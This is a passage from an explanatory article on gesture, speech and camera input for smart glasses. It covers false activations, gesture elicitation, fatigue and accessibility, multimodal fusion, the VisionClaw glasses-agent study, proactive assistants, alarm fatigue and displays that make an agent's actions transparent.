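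With the snap, 18 of the 20 participants had no false activations. One participant compared it to the "casing on the big red button". But the armband missed 19% of snaps when people stopped to steer a small robot, and 25% when they only had to dismiss an alarm, sometimes while carrying on with what they were doing. Participants said they preferred missed snaps to false activations, although several misses in a row frustrated them. This preference was partly hypothetical, since hardly anyone had experienced a false activation.

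The team also reports that the system ignored more than 99.9% of unrelated movement, but at 20 comparisons a second, even a 0.1% error rate could mean over 1,000 false activations in a 16-hour day. The actual counts of false activations are better evidence, but they come from only about 20 minutes of everyday activity per person. One participant, whom the team left out of the main results, had seven false activations in a session of about 90 minutes. At that rate, a 16-hour day would bring about 75.

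A sensor must recognize a wake gesture reliably, and the wearer must be willing to make it. In *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026), a motion sensor detected a deliberate wrist shake 88% of the time, and a shoulder shrug or an elbow flap 95% of the time, but a wearer may not want to flap an elbow in a meeting. Whitmire and colleagues use two checks in their wristband. The wearer double-taps to wake it, and an optical sensor must detect a flat surface under the hand. This is a sensible response to clustered errors, because an accidental movement that triggers the motion sensor won't necessarily happen over a flat surface.

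Dwell time lets a person select something without a special gesture, by looking at it or keeping a finger on it for a set period. *EyeTAP* cites one gaze system that used 325 milliseconds and another, for typing, that required a longer look for less probable letters. A short dwell can select something the person is only looking at, while a long one slows down every command. In Whitmire and colleagues' music player, choosing a song takes one second. The Apple Vision Pro headset avoids the wait by using gaze to pick the target and a pinch to confirm it, as *Visual Hand Gesture Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025) describes. The wearer can then look at things without selecting them, provided she doesn't pinch by accident.

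A wake gesture establishes that the wearer wants something, but it can't prevent the system from choosing the wrong lamp. A confirmation step can, if the glasses show her which lamp they are about to control. But this adds a step to every command, and a person who confirms a hundred times a day may stop reading the prompts, a problem that also affects approval prompts for AI agents. Undo adds no step when the system is right, but it depends on the person noticing an error while it is still reversible. That is easy with a skipped song and hard with a silenced smoke alarm, because she expects the alarm to be silent on a normal day.

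### How designers choose gestures

Designers often ask future users what the gestures should be. In an elicitation study, the researcher shows participants the effect of a command, such as a song being skipped, and asks each to invent a gesture for it. The researcher groups similar proposals, measures how much participants agree, and usually assigns the most popular gesture to the command. *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) cites reviews that found over 267 such studies, with an average of 25 participants and 16 commands.

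The standard measure is the agreement rate. Vatavu and Wobbrock, in *Formalizing Agreement Analysis for Elicitation Studies*, define it as the number of pairs of participants who proposed the same gesture, divided by the number of all possible pairs. If $n$ people take part and $n_i$ of them propose gesture $i$, then

$$AR = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

Suppose 20 people propose gestures for "cancel": 10 swipe left, 6 push a palm forward and 4 shake a finger. Then

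$$AR = \frac{10 \cdot 9 + 6 \cdot 5 + 4 \cdot 3}{20 \cdot 19} = \frac{132}{380} \approx 0.35$$

An older formula, which adds up the squared shares, gives 0.38 because it counts each person as agreeing with herself.

*Exploring Mid-Air Hand Interaction in Data Visualization* (2023) classes agreement rates between 0.3 and 0.5 as high. Yet half of these 20 people wanted something other than the winning gesture. *Fallacies of Agreement* criticizes the rate for ignoring chance agreement. If everyone picked at random from three gestures, any two people would match a third of the time, giving an expected rate of 0.33, which would also count as high. It also found that common significance tests for comparing agreement rates report a difference where none exists more than 40% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

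The score also depends on what the researcher counts as the same gesture, as *Eliciting Gestures for Novel Note-taking Interactions* (2021) found with its own data. If the researcher above counted the palm push and the finger shake as versions of "stop", the split would be 10 to 10 and the rate would rise to 0.47. Agreement can be low even with generous grouping. In *Collaboratively Eliciting Gestures for Geospatial Data Exploration on an MSE* (2026), 1,152 proposals fell into 166 distinct interactions, and the most popular proposal for a command averaged only 18.6% consensus.

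People also bring habits from older devices, which researchers call legacy bias. Someone who spreads two fingers in the air to enlarge a picture learned that on a phone. According to the research group NUILab, there is no single natural vocabulary, because what participants propose depends on how researchers ask, what they show and what participants have used before. Showing a command as text, for example, leads people to say that text aloud. Vatavu and Wobbrock cite earlier studies in which culture also influenced the proposals. In Bulgaria, for instance, a nod traditionally means no.

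Legacy bias can help, because a familiar gesture needs little teaching. But NUILab reports that people remember gestures they invented themselves far better than sets that came from experts or elicitation studies, which supports letting each user choose their own. When the group compared working controls, touch was often faster and easier to use than gaze or voice, even where participants had named gaze as their favourite. People's proposals and preferences are therefore weak evidence of what will work.

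Elicitation has another weakness that the agreement rate doesn't measure. Gestures that many people find obvious, such as pointing and waving, tend to be ones they already make all day, and they were common in Freeman and colleagues' living room. Before adopting the most popular proposal, a designer should test it against recordings of ordinary activity.

### Tired arms

Holding an arm in the air soon hurts, an effect known as "gorilla arm". *Visual Hand Gesture Recognition with Deep Learning* cites evidence that small changes in elbow height greatly extend comfortable use. One common measure of fatigue, Consumed Endurance, estimates how much of the shoulder's capacity a movement uses. In *Designing Fatigue-Aware VR Interfaces via Biomechanical Models*, Voleti and Poullis (2026) note that this measure ignores light effort and recovery during rest. They simulated an arm with 32 muscles, using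 a fatigue model that includes recovery, and had software search for the placement of three virtual buttons that tired the arm least. Human participants then reported less fatigue with that layout than with buttons in the centre.

Handing work over to the system also reduces arm fatigue. In *Can You Move These Over There?* (2025), people arranging virtual objects rated their fatigue at 4.8 on the ten-point Borg scale with manual control, 3.5 with voice commands and 2.5 with an assistant based on a language model.

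Small gestures made close to the body are the usual remedy for gorilla arm, but they can make the Midas touch worse. Freeman and colleagues noticed that people made deliberate gestures farther from the body than most everyday movements, and that difference is lost when people gesture in their laps. Fatigue also makes gestures harder to recognise. In the living-room study, participants' gestures became subtler and more individual over the course of an hour. In the armband experiment, Eddy and colleagues left another participant out of the main results, who reported severe muscle fatigue and had 141 missed snaps.

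### People whose movements the system misreads

A high median success rate can conceal poor results for some people. In Whitmire and colleagues' study, the median success rate for touching and holding a surface was 97%, but the mean was only 83% because a few of the 15 participants did much worse than the rest. For one participant, the system registered an early release in 43% of trials. The wristband comes in two sizes, and people with wrists near the limits of either size get a weaker signal.

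The differences can be larger for disabled people. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) lists tremor, spasms and fatigue among the likely causes of failure, and adds that medication can change how someone moves within a day. A morning calibration may therefore not work in the afternoon. In *A Flexible and Modular Body-Machine Interface for Individuals Living with Severe Disabilities* (2020), accuracy averaged about 97% across five participants but was 88% for one, whose left finger had little range of motion. For another, who had spasms, the system recognised one gesture only 64% of the time.

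Camera tracking may also work better for some skin tones than others, because it has to separate the hand from the background. *Hand tracking for immersive virtual reality* (2021) raised this as a possible problem that had received no explicit attention, and gave no error rates by skin tone.

Filters against false activations can widen these gaps. If a system detects someone's gesture 60% of the time, only 36 of every 100 commands pass the two-gesture rule, compared with 86 for the wearer in the earlier calculation. A looser threshold would help that person but cause more accidental activations. Changing the gestures is usually better. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), accuracy was about 12% lower on the right hand than on the left, so the researchers cut the right hand's set from five gestures to three, and its accuracy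 rose. *AdaptType* (2026) cites research showing that people with upper-body motor impairments differ considerably in which body parts they use for gestures, so a single set for disabled users wouldn't solve the problem either.

In *AdaptaFace*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt a facial-gesture system to its user without retraining it. Their software learns which facial movement a person can make comfortably. When it detects that movement, it slightly alters the camera image so that an ordinary gesture recogniser reads the movement as the intended command. Attackers use the same technique to fool image recognition. Among 16 people with motor impairments, task completion rose from 59.7% to 90.5%. The method worked much less well when the team tested alterations prepared for one recogniser on another, so a person couldn't yet carry it from device to device.

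Before building it, the team interviewed 12 people with motor impairments. Many found repeated calibration tiring, and one said a system picked up her expressions only if she exaggerated them. They also wanted to know how the system had interpreted their movements, so they could tell whether their own face or the software had caused a command to fail.

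## How speech, gesture and camera images are combined into one request

A pinch can be a complete command, but many gestures mean nothing by themselves. When the woman in her friend's living room points and says "buy me one of those", the system has to combine the action she names and the object she points at into one request. Researchers call this step fusion.

### "Put that there"

*Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes an MIT system that was one of the first to combine speech and pointing. The user sat about eight feet from a wall-sized screen that showed coloured shapes, sometimes over a map. A magnetic sensor on a watchband measured where the arm was pointing, and a white cross marked that spot on the screen. The speech recogniser had a vocabulary of up to 120 words and accepted sentences of up to five words.

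When the user said "put that there", the computer recorded the position of the cross at the word "that" and looked up which shape was under it. At the word "there", it recorded the position again and moved the shape. Bolt compared the spoken word to a button for the cursor. Because the computer recorded the position when the user spoke the word, she could hesitate as long as she liked before saying it. She also didn't need to know the shape's name, because "that" meant whatever was under the cross.

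The shape briefly lost its colour when the system picked it, so the user could see which one she was about to move. In a related paper, *Put-that-there*, Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen assumed that speech recognition would never be fully accurate, and their system asked the user aloud when a request was ambiguous. Glasses without a display can ask aloud too, but they can't show the wearer a cross on the lamp.

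### Merging early or late

Put-That-There worked out the words and the arm position separately and then merged the results, which is late fusion. In early fusion, a single model receives the uninterpreted signals together. Late fusion lets engineers build and replace each recogniser independently, but each recogniser discards detail that might have helped the other. Early fusion keeps that detail but needs training data in which people used both channels at once.

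The best way to combine these signals also depends on their timing. According to Holler and Levinson (2019), the lips can move 100 to 300 milliseconds before the sound they produce, while a gesture that refers to something can precede the matching word by several hundred milliseconds to several seconds. Lip reading therefore suits early fusion, but with pointing, a system has to work out which gesture belongs to which word.

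QuickSet, a pen-and-voice system for setting up military training exercises on a map, shows how late fusion handles this. Johnston, Cohen and colleagues (1997), in *Unification-based Multimodal Integration*, give the example of adding a line to the map. By voice alone it took 24 words, most of them coordinates. With QuickSet the user drew the line and said "phase line green". The system combined the two like this:

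1. The speech and pen recognisers each propose what the input might mean. The pen recogniser gives several readings with a probability for each, because a short mark could be a point or a small line.
2. Each reading becomes a partly completed form. "M1A1 platoon", a tank unit, produces a form with a blank for the location, and only a point can fill it.
3. The system checks the times. It considers a pair if speech and pen overlap, or if the speech starts within three to four seconds of the end of the pen stroke.
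4. It tries every reading of the speech with every reading of the pen mark and discards pairs that don't fit. The tank platoon fits only the point. If the user had said "barbed wire", only the line would fit.
5. It multiplies the probabilities of the two readings in each remaining pair and carries out the most probable command.

The time window in step 3 delays some commands. Some pen symbols are complete commands, but QuickSet can't carry them out immediately because the user may be about to say something that changes their meaning. A longer window accommodates slow speakers but delays everyone else and makes false pairings more likely. If the woman points at the lamp while talking about it and three seconds later accepts a cup of tea with "yes, I'll take one", a system with QuickSet's window could pair her words with the earlier gesture and buy the lamp.

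### How people combine speech and gesture

Sharon Oviatt, one of QuickSet's developers, studied how people use two input channels. Her *Ten Myths of Multimodal Interaction* (1999) compares ten common beliefs with the evidence, most of it from people using a pen and speech with maps.

| Belief | What the research showed |
|---|---|
| People who have several channels will use them together | Nearly everyone preferred having both, but only 20% of commands combined them. The share was 86% for commands about positions on the map and under 1% for general ones such as printing |
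| Speaking and pointing is the usual combination | It made up 14% of combined commands. People more often drew shapes and symbols or wrote |
| The signals arrive at the same time | About half the time one followed the other, with a gap of one or two seconds |
| Speech is the main channel | When one signal followed the other, the pen came first 99% of the time |
| People speak the same way with or without a pen | They said less. One user drew a rectangle and said "Add dock", but by voice alone needed a whole sentence and corrected herself halfway through |
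| The channels repeat each other | Even when people were correcting the system, speech and pen repeated the same content less than 1% of the time |
| Two unreliable recognisers make an even less reliable system | Each can correct the other's errors |
| Everyone combines the channels in the same way | In one study, four of 11 people overlapped them and seven used them in turn |
| One channel can replace another | An exact shape is easy to draw and hard to describe, and gaze often conveys nothing intentional |
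| The main benefit is speed | Map tasks went about 10% faster, while errors and stumbling speech fell by 36 to 50% |

These findings are a problem for any system that copies Bolt's rule of checking the hand at the word "that". Oviatt estimated that users say such a word while pointing to what it refers to in as few as 25% of commands. A fixed time window works better, and one that adapts to each user would probably work better still, because each person's habit showed in their first commands and lasted the whole session.

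The percentages may not carry over to glasses. A pen stroke starts when the pen touches the screen and ends when it lifts, but a gesture in the air has no clear beginning or end. People wearing glasses also have nothing to draw on, so pointing probably makes up far more than 14% of their combined requests. The finding that people rarely repeat in gesture what they say aloud seems more likely to hold, since linguists had also found it in ordinary conversation. It means that a system usually can't check the words by looking for the same information in the gesture.

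### How one channel corrects another

Two channels can correct each other even when they carry different content, because most combinations of their inputs make no sense. Oviatt (2000), in *Taming Recognition Errors with a Multimodal Interface*, describes a user who said "zoom out" and drew a checkmark. The speech recogniser ranked "zoom out" fourth, but its top three guesses each required a circle or a question mark, and neither was among the pen recogniser's guesses. The QuickSet system therefore discarded those three and zoomed out.

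Probabilities can settle a case that the rules leave open. Suppose the glasses' speech recogniser assigns a probability of 0.6 to "clamp" and 0.4 to "lamp", while the camera's recogniser assigns 0.8 to the user pointing at the lamp and 0.2 to the user pointing at a clamp on the same desk. Multiplying gives 0.32 for the lamp and 0.12 for the clamp, so the system chooses the lamp even though "clamp" scored higher on speech alone. This works only if the two recognisers tend to fail for different reasons, as when street noise garbles speech but doesn't affect the camera image.

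Oviatt and her colleagues tested the idea on eight native English speakers and eight people with a range of foreign accents. About one command in eight succeeded only because one channel corrected an error in the other, and the error rate for speech was 41% lower than when speech was processed alone. The accented speakers benefited most. Their speech recognition was 9.5% worse than that of the native speakers, but once pen input was included, the difference was no longer statistically significant. With groups this small, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

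In another test, 22 people gave half their commands in a quiet room and half while walking through a cafeteria. The pen reduced errors by 19 to 35%, depending on the microphone. It helped in both places, but the drop in performance from walking through the noise shrank only from 10% to 8%.

In both studies, people used speech and pen together for every command. When they could choose, they combined them only 20% of the time. If the remaining commands had the same error rate and gained nothing, a 41% reduction in errors would come to about 8% overall. Having a choice of channels also helps because people avoid the one they expect to fail, so they would write a foreign surname, for example, instead of saying it.

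Fusion can also prevent false activations. When QuickSet's microphone was always on, the recogniser sometimes detected "M1A1 platoon" in unrelated sound. The system ignored the phrase if nobody had marked a place on the map. The same rule would prevent a system from acting when someone talks about lamps without pointing at one, but it can't be applied to commands that need only one channel.

### Weighting two estimates of the same thing

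Sometimes two channels do measure the same quantity. If the glasses track both the woman's eyes and her finger, each gives a direction in which the lamp should lie. The standard way to combine such estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, the square of its typical error $\sigma$:

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2} \qquad\qquad \sigma_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}}$$

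Suppose gaze has a typical error of 2 degrees and pointing 4 degrees. The inverse variances are 1/2² = 0.25 and 1/4² = 0.0625, which add up to 0.3125. Gaze gets a weight of 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8 and pointing gets 0.2. The combined error is 1/√0.3125, or about 1.8 degrees, which is about 6 centimetres at a distance of two metres. If the lamp is 10 degrees to the right according to gaze and 15 according to pointing, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11 degrees.

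No other weighting gives a smaller error, provided that the two errors are independent and neither channel is consistently off to one side. Adding the finger only reduces the error from 2 degrees to 1.8. If pointing were as accurate as gaze, the error would drop to 1.4. The calculation goes wrong if the glasses have slipped down her nose, because both measurements may shift in the same direction and averaging won't remove the shift.

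People seem to combine sight and sound roughly by weighting each according to its reliability. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* cites many studies in which observers did this nearly optimally. But those experiments covered the special case in which both signals came from the same source, and according to the paper, always merging them would be harmful in ordinary surroundings.

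The rule gives a wrong answer when the channels refer to different things. Suppose the woman points at the lamp but looks at her friend, whose face is 20 degrees from it. The weighted estimate lies 4 degrees from the friend's face and 16 degrees from the lamp, so the glasses select a point just beside her friend's head. The formula accounts for how precise the channels are but not whether they agree, so it still gives an error of 1.8 degrees and makes the wrong estimate look more certain than either measurement alone.

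A better system first estimates whether the two signals have the same target. *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2007) presented a model that does this for the location of sights and sounds, and the model accurately predicted how people combined them in two experiments. The same reasoning applies to the lamp. If gaze and finger have one target, the gap between them comes only from measurement error, with a typical size of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 degrees. If they have different targets, suppose that any gap up to 60 degrees on either side is equally likely. Suppose also that one target and two were equally likely beforehand. A gap of 5 degrees then makes a single target almost six times as likely as two. At 10 degrees the odds are about even, and at 20 degrees two targets are about 2,000 times as likely. The glasses should then stop averaging and either ask which one she means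 or rely on the finger, since people often look at a friend while pointing at something they want to buy.

### When one model does the fusion and can act

QuickSet's designers had to write down which words fit which marks, whereas a multimodal model learns such relations from data. It receives sound and images in one stream and interprets them together, so nobody has to list the possible objects or set a time window. In *VisionClaw*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected such a model to an AI agent so the person wearing the glasses could request an action as well as an answer.

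VisionClaw runs on a version of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses that has a camera, microphones and speakers but no display. The glasses send sound and video through a phone to Gemini Live, a Google model that processes the audio directly instead of first turning it into text, which preserves the tone of voice. To save bandwidth and cost, the phone sends only about one image a second, compressed to half quality. When the wearer asks for a task, such as adding eggs to a shopping list, the model writes a short description of it. The app sends this description to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use a browser, email, a calendar and smart-home devices. OpenClaw carries out the task and returns the result to Gemini, which tells the wearer.

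At one image a second, a pointing gesture that lasts half a second has about an even chance of falling between two images. Holding up a product works better, and many of VisionClaw's users did that. Another weak point is the handoff from the model to the agent. If the model misreads the label, the agent receives a clear instruction to buy the wrong product. QuickSet ranked its possible interpretations, so a designer could see when two were close, but the wearer can't tell from a spoken "done" that there was any doubt.

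A misreading also does more harm when the system acts on it. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) argue in *From Seeing to Acting* that a person can retry after a wrong answer, but an unauthorised purchase or a false entry in the system's memory can cause trouble long afterwards.

### How VisionClaw performed in the laboratory

Liu and colleagues had 12 people do four tasks with each of three systems. The first was VisionClaw. The second was the same agent on a phone, without a camera, so people had to type or say everything it needed to know. With the third, people wore the glasses and could ask Gemini about what they saw, but had to do the task themselves. The table gives the average time and the share of people who succeeded.

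| Task | VisionClaw | Agent on a phone | Glasses without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the details of a receipt as a note | 102 s, 58% | 128 s, 100% | 149 s, 100% |
| Draft an email to the author of a printed paper | 106 s, 83% | 131 s, 67% | 216 s, 100% |
| Look up a book and put it in the cart if its rating is above 4.5 | 93 s, 100% | 101 s, 92% | 89 s, 92% |
| Control a light bulb | 41 s, 100% | 32 s, 100% | 86 s, 100% |

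Over all four tasks, VisionClaw was 13% faster than the phone agent and 37% faster than the glasses without an agent. The advantage over the glasses is much better supported, at least for email and the light bulb, where it was statistically significant. VisionClaw was not significantly faster than the phone agent on any single task. Most of the gain over the glasses alone therefore seems to come from having an agent, and it is less clear how much the camera adds.

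With receipts, VisionClaw was about 25 seconds faster than the phone, but five of 12 people ended up with a wrong or incomplete note, mostly because the system misread small print. Even this difference in errors wasn't significant with so few people, and sharper images or a newer model might remove much of it. The times in the table don't include any time spent later finding and fixing a wrong total.

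People also rated the systems from 1 to 7. The phone agent scored highest for feeling in control of the system's actions, at 5.7, followed by VisionClaw at 5.1 and the glasses without an agent at 4.7. The trust scores, in the same order, were 5.1, 4.9 and 4.3. Liu and colleagues suggest that VisionClaw gave people more control than the glasses alone because it took less effort to use. Their statistics don't establish this, because the only significant difference in control was between the phone agent and the glasses alone. None of the differences in trust was significant. The phone agent may have scored well because people had to put the request into words themselves and could see it on a screen, though the study didn't test this.

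Participants were as confident on average that VisionClaw had done the task correctly as they were with the glasses without an agent, rating both 5.1, although they succeeded 85% of the time with VisionClaw and 98% without the agent. A study of twelve people is too small to settle whether confidence really fails to follow accuracy, but larger experiments on overreliance address that question directly. Some participants were still wary, including one who said that "you will always have to double check".

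### Four researchers and 555 requests

Four of the researchers then wore VisionClaw in daily life in February and March 2026, for an average of about 14 days each. They made 555 requests over 25.8 hours of use. Of these, 30% were to look something up, 19% to shop and 16% to save information. The rest involved messages, recalling earlier events, and controlling devices or automating tasks. Only 39% of the requests used the camera, which fits Oviatt's finding that people combine channels when the task calls for it.

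Because VisionClaw was always on, a request could refer to something in the past. One researcher asked it to save a conversation only after the conversation had turned out to be worth keeping. Another asked about a printed paper without noticing that it was no longer in view, and the system used an earlier image. QuickSet would have stopped waiting after four seconds. VisionClaw's longer memory was useful, but it also gives the model more old objects to choose from, and the wearer may not notice when the model chooses one.

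The typical response took 12 seconds. On a phone, people would have watched a loading symbol, but with the glasses they kept brushing their teeth or cooking, and the wait bothered them less. Liu and colleagues describe this as calm in Weiser's sense. But the glasses gave so little feedback that the researchers often couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had silently failed, and one compared giving a command to a "lottery". They were happy to delegate small tasks, but for purchases and emails to important contacts they still checked the result on a screen.

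These users had built the system and knew how it worked. Other users might be less patient with its failures and less aware of when to check.

Both the laboratory participants and the researchers wanted more feedback during and after a task, so that they could review what the agent was doing, step in, or edit the result. Showing this feedback on a phone would require the wearer to take it out, hold it and look at it, so she would lose the free hands and attention that made the glasses worth wearing. Spoken updates leave her hands free but interrupt whatever she is listening to. Liu and colleagues found small visual cues at the edge of the lens more promising, but VisionClaw's glasses could not show them.

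A screen doesn't have to undo the benefit if it appears only when a mistake would be serious. In the diary study, "add this to my cart" was a common request. Because a cart delays the purchase, the wearer can add items without looking at a screen, then check them all once before she pays. This works for purchases like lamps, but not for an email that the agent sends immediately.

### Assistants that act before anyone asks

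The wearer has to speak before VisionClaw does anything, which is awkward in public or during a conversation. Liu and colleagues imagine a proactive assistant that acts without a request, such as by bringing up the shopping list when the wearer enters a grocery store or reading reviews of a product as soon as she picks it up.

Such an assistant has to judge what the wearer needs and whether this is a good moment to help. Liu and colleagues list several 2025 prototypes that do this in different ways. Satori models the wearer's beliefs, desires and intentions to work out what would help her next. ProMemAssist models her working memory, the few things she can keep in mind at once, to decide when to help. Mirai, which Pattie Maes co-developed, gives nudges in an "inner voice" based on what the wearer is doing.

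Whatever the sensors, the decision comes down to a comparison. Let $p$ be the probability that the wearer wants the help, $B$ the benefit if she does and $C$ the cost if she doesn't. Stepping in is worthwhile when $pB > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If a useful reminder saves her 30 seconds and an unwanted one wastes 10, the assistant should speak whenever $p$ is above 0.25. If ordering a lamp unasked saves two minutes and returning an unwanted one takes 20, the assistant should be more than 91% sure she wants it before ordering. It can therefore be sure enough to offer her something but not to buy it. The harm from an interruption also depends on when it happens, since one that wastes 10 seconds at home could be dangerous while she crosses a road.

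It is hard to know $p$ without a spoken request. As with the wristband's false activations, small error rates add up, because a person picks up hundreds of objects for each one she wants to read reviews of. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* that proactive help can save effort, but warn that it can also interrupt, reveal private information or act on an uncertain guess about what the wearer intends.

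The evidence so far doesn't show how people would live with this kind of assistant. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier ones did specific jobs, such as recalling information or guiding someone through a procedure, and nobody had followed users of a general-purpose one over a long period. They leave open how proactive help would affect people's decisions and sense of agency. Gao and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to October 2026, still list proactive assistance under human control as a direction for research.

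An agent can also take the initiative to ask the user a question. Liu and colleagues cite Morae, a 2025 system that operates software on a user's behalf and pauses when it reaches a choice that depends on the user's preferences. In the lamp example, such an agent could find the seller and compare prices without being told to, then stop and ask whether the user wants the desk lamp or the floor lamp.

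## How dashboards use sight, sound and touch to show what an AI is doing

When an agent asks the wearer whether she wants the desk lamp or the floor lamp, she learns that it is about to buy something and that her request was ambiguous. When it goes ahead without asking, she can rely only on its dashboard, which can be a line of text, a spoken sentence or a buzz on the wrist. These differ a lot in how much they help her intervene.

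### Knowing enough to step in

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, developed a theory of what she called situation awareness. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, summarize its three levels, which look like this for the lamp order:

1. **Perceive.** The wearer notices that the glasses have ordered a floor lamp for $140.
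2. **Understand.** She realizes that this is the wrong lamp, because she pointed at the one on the desk.
3. **Predict.** She knows that the shop will pack the lamp within the hour, and that after that she will have to send it back.

Each level builds on the one before. A chime that means "order placed" doesn't complete the first level because it leaves out what the glasses ordered. The text "floor lamp, $140" completes it, and she can reach the second level by herself because she remembers what she pointed at. She can't work out the deadline for cancelling, so the dashboard has to supply it.

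Many failures happen at the first level. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of research on robots that share control with people, attributes a large part of problems with situation awareness to interfaces that didn't present information clearly. The researchers who wore VisionClaw had this problem when they couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had failed.

Situation awareness is hard to measure. Researchers can freeze a simulation and quiz people about it, or ask them to rate their own awareness. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covers an experiment in which a better display improved people's quiz answers but not their ratings. The ratings may mostly reflect how confident people are that they know what is going on.

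### Which sense should carry the message

The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that people have several partly separate mental resources instead of one general supply of attention. His multiple resource theory classifies tasks by whether the information arrives through the eyes or the ears, whether it is spatial or verbal, and whether the person is perceiving and thinking or is responding. Two tasks should interfere with each other more when they share more of these features. Other researchers have extended the theory to touch.

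Suppose the wearer is crossing a road when the order goes through. Text on the lens would compete with the traffic for her eyes, which she needs to judge distances. A spoken "floor lamp ordered" would interfere less because it uses hearing and language rather than sight and spatial judgment. If she is talking to her friend instead, the spoken message is the worst choice because the conversation already requires both hearing and language. A vibration would interfere with neither activity, but it can convey only the few messages whose patterns she has learned.

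Under the theory, a sound can still compete with anything else she has to think about, because working out that the order is wrong takes thought whichever sense she uses. A buzz can easily alert her that something has happened, but she still has to understand what it means. Speech also disappears once she has heard it. She can reread a price on the lens but has to remember one she heard, which is a reason to put details she may want to check somewhere she can return to.

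Testing the theory takes more than comparing a sound with a picture. A spoken message may do better because people don't have to move their eyes, and a sudden sound may get a quick response by pulling attention away from the main task. A fair test therefore has to place the visual message close to where people are looking and measure how well they do on both tasks.

Experiments in realistic settings often change several things at once. In one that van de Merwe and colleagues describe, Skraaning and Jamieson gave licensed nuclear control room operators spoken as well as visual information about what the automation was doing. The operators rated their awareness higher when the spoken messages covered both which equipment had failed and why, but not when they covered only the failure. The gain therefore seems to have come at least partly from the content of the messages, and the experiment doesn't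 show how much adding a second sense contributed.

### Alarms, and why people stop answering them

An alarm is the simplest kind of dashboard. It stays silent until a measurement crosses a threshold that the designer chose. As with a gesture detector, a threshold that reduces misses also causes more false alarms. Most of the harm from a false alarm comes later, because people learn to ignore alarms, whereas a gesture detector's false activation does harm immediately.

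Suppose the glasses sound a warning when an order looks wrong, and 10 of every 1,000 orders are wrong. Suppose also that the share of warnings the wearer checks gradually comes to roughly match the share that are real. The table compares two warning thresholds.

| Per 1,000 orders | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders that set off the alarm | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct orders that set it off | 5%, or about 50 | 0.5%, or about 5 |
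| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 55% |
| Wrong orders the wearer catches | 1.4 | 3.3 |

With the low threshold, the detector misses only one wrong order, but the wearer ignores most of the alarms and catches fewer than half as many mistakes as she would with the less sensitive alarm. Real people won't follow the assumption exactly, and they will answer a fire alarm more readily than a warning about a lamp. Still, a designer who tests only the detector will choose the wrong threshold here.

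This loss of response is called alarm fatigue, and it is best known in hospital wards, where many monitors can sound during a shift. It also affects automation in general. Chen and colleagues name a high rate of false alarms as the most likely reason people distrust an automated system and stop using it.

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. An alarm that hardly ever misses a problem leads to too much reliance, because the wearer stops checking her orders and won't notice a wrong one that doesn't set it off.

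A graded alarm can show how likely a problem is, for example by adding "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high". *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports mixed evidence on such alarms. They helped in some experiments where people were also doing another task. In other experiments, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, and knowing how certain their automated aid was didn't help, whether the aid gave its certainty as a rating, odds or a percentage.

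A study of pilots suggests when such information is useful. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), discussed in the same article, gave pilots an automated aid for decisions about ice forming on the aircraft in flight. Some pilots also saw a graph of the aid's current confidence. The aid's advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice. Many rejected all low-confidence advice, which was usually the right decision but meant they also rejected the quarter of it that was correct.

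The 2024 experiment used the labels "highly confident" and "somewhat confident", which stood for 90% and 60% accuracy. The 67 students who saw these labels followed the advice less often when it was labelled "somewhat confident". They rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, so the labels gave no overall benefit.

The difference between 25% and 60% probably explains much of this. When people have two options and no way to check, they do best to follow any advice that is more likely right than wrong. They should therefore choose the opposite of advice labeled 25%, but still follow advice labeled 60%. The 60% label only gives them a reason to check more carefully, which is no use if checking doesn't help them find the error.

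### Displays that show an agent's goals, reasons and forecasts

An alarm can alert the wearer to an order that looks wrong, but it doesn't show why the agent chose that lamp. Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which adapts Endsley's levels of situation awareness to describe what a display should show about an agent. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including its constraints. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain the forecast is.

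In one application, soldiers supervised a small robot that traveled with their squad. The display showed the robot's battery level to indicate its state. A clock symbol meant the robot had chosen its route to save time, a red box beside the clock meant it predicted a loss of time, and a light red border meant uncertainty.

The levels in the SAT model, unlike Endsley's, don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. That suits smart glasses, which have little room to show the AI's reasons. For example, "Floor lamp, $140, can't cancel after six" covers levels 1 and 3.

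The word "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. Van de Merwe and colleagues explain that some engineers call a system transparent when people can see *through* it, as when someone operating a distant robot feels present at the site and forgets the machinery in between. This is close to Weiser's invisible tool. In the SAT model, transparency means that people can see *into* the system, which requires making the agent more noticeable.

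Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to help people accept an agent's advice more often when it is right and reject it more often when it is wrong. If an agent is unreliable, a good display should reveal that, and people should trust it less.

### What these displays do for performance and workload

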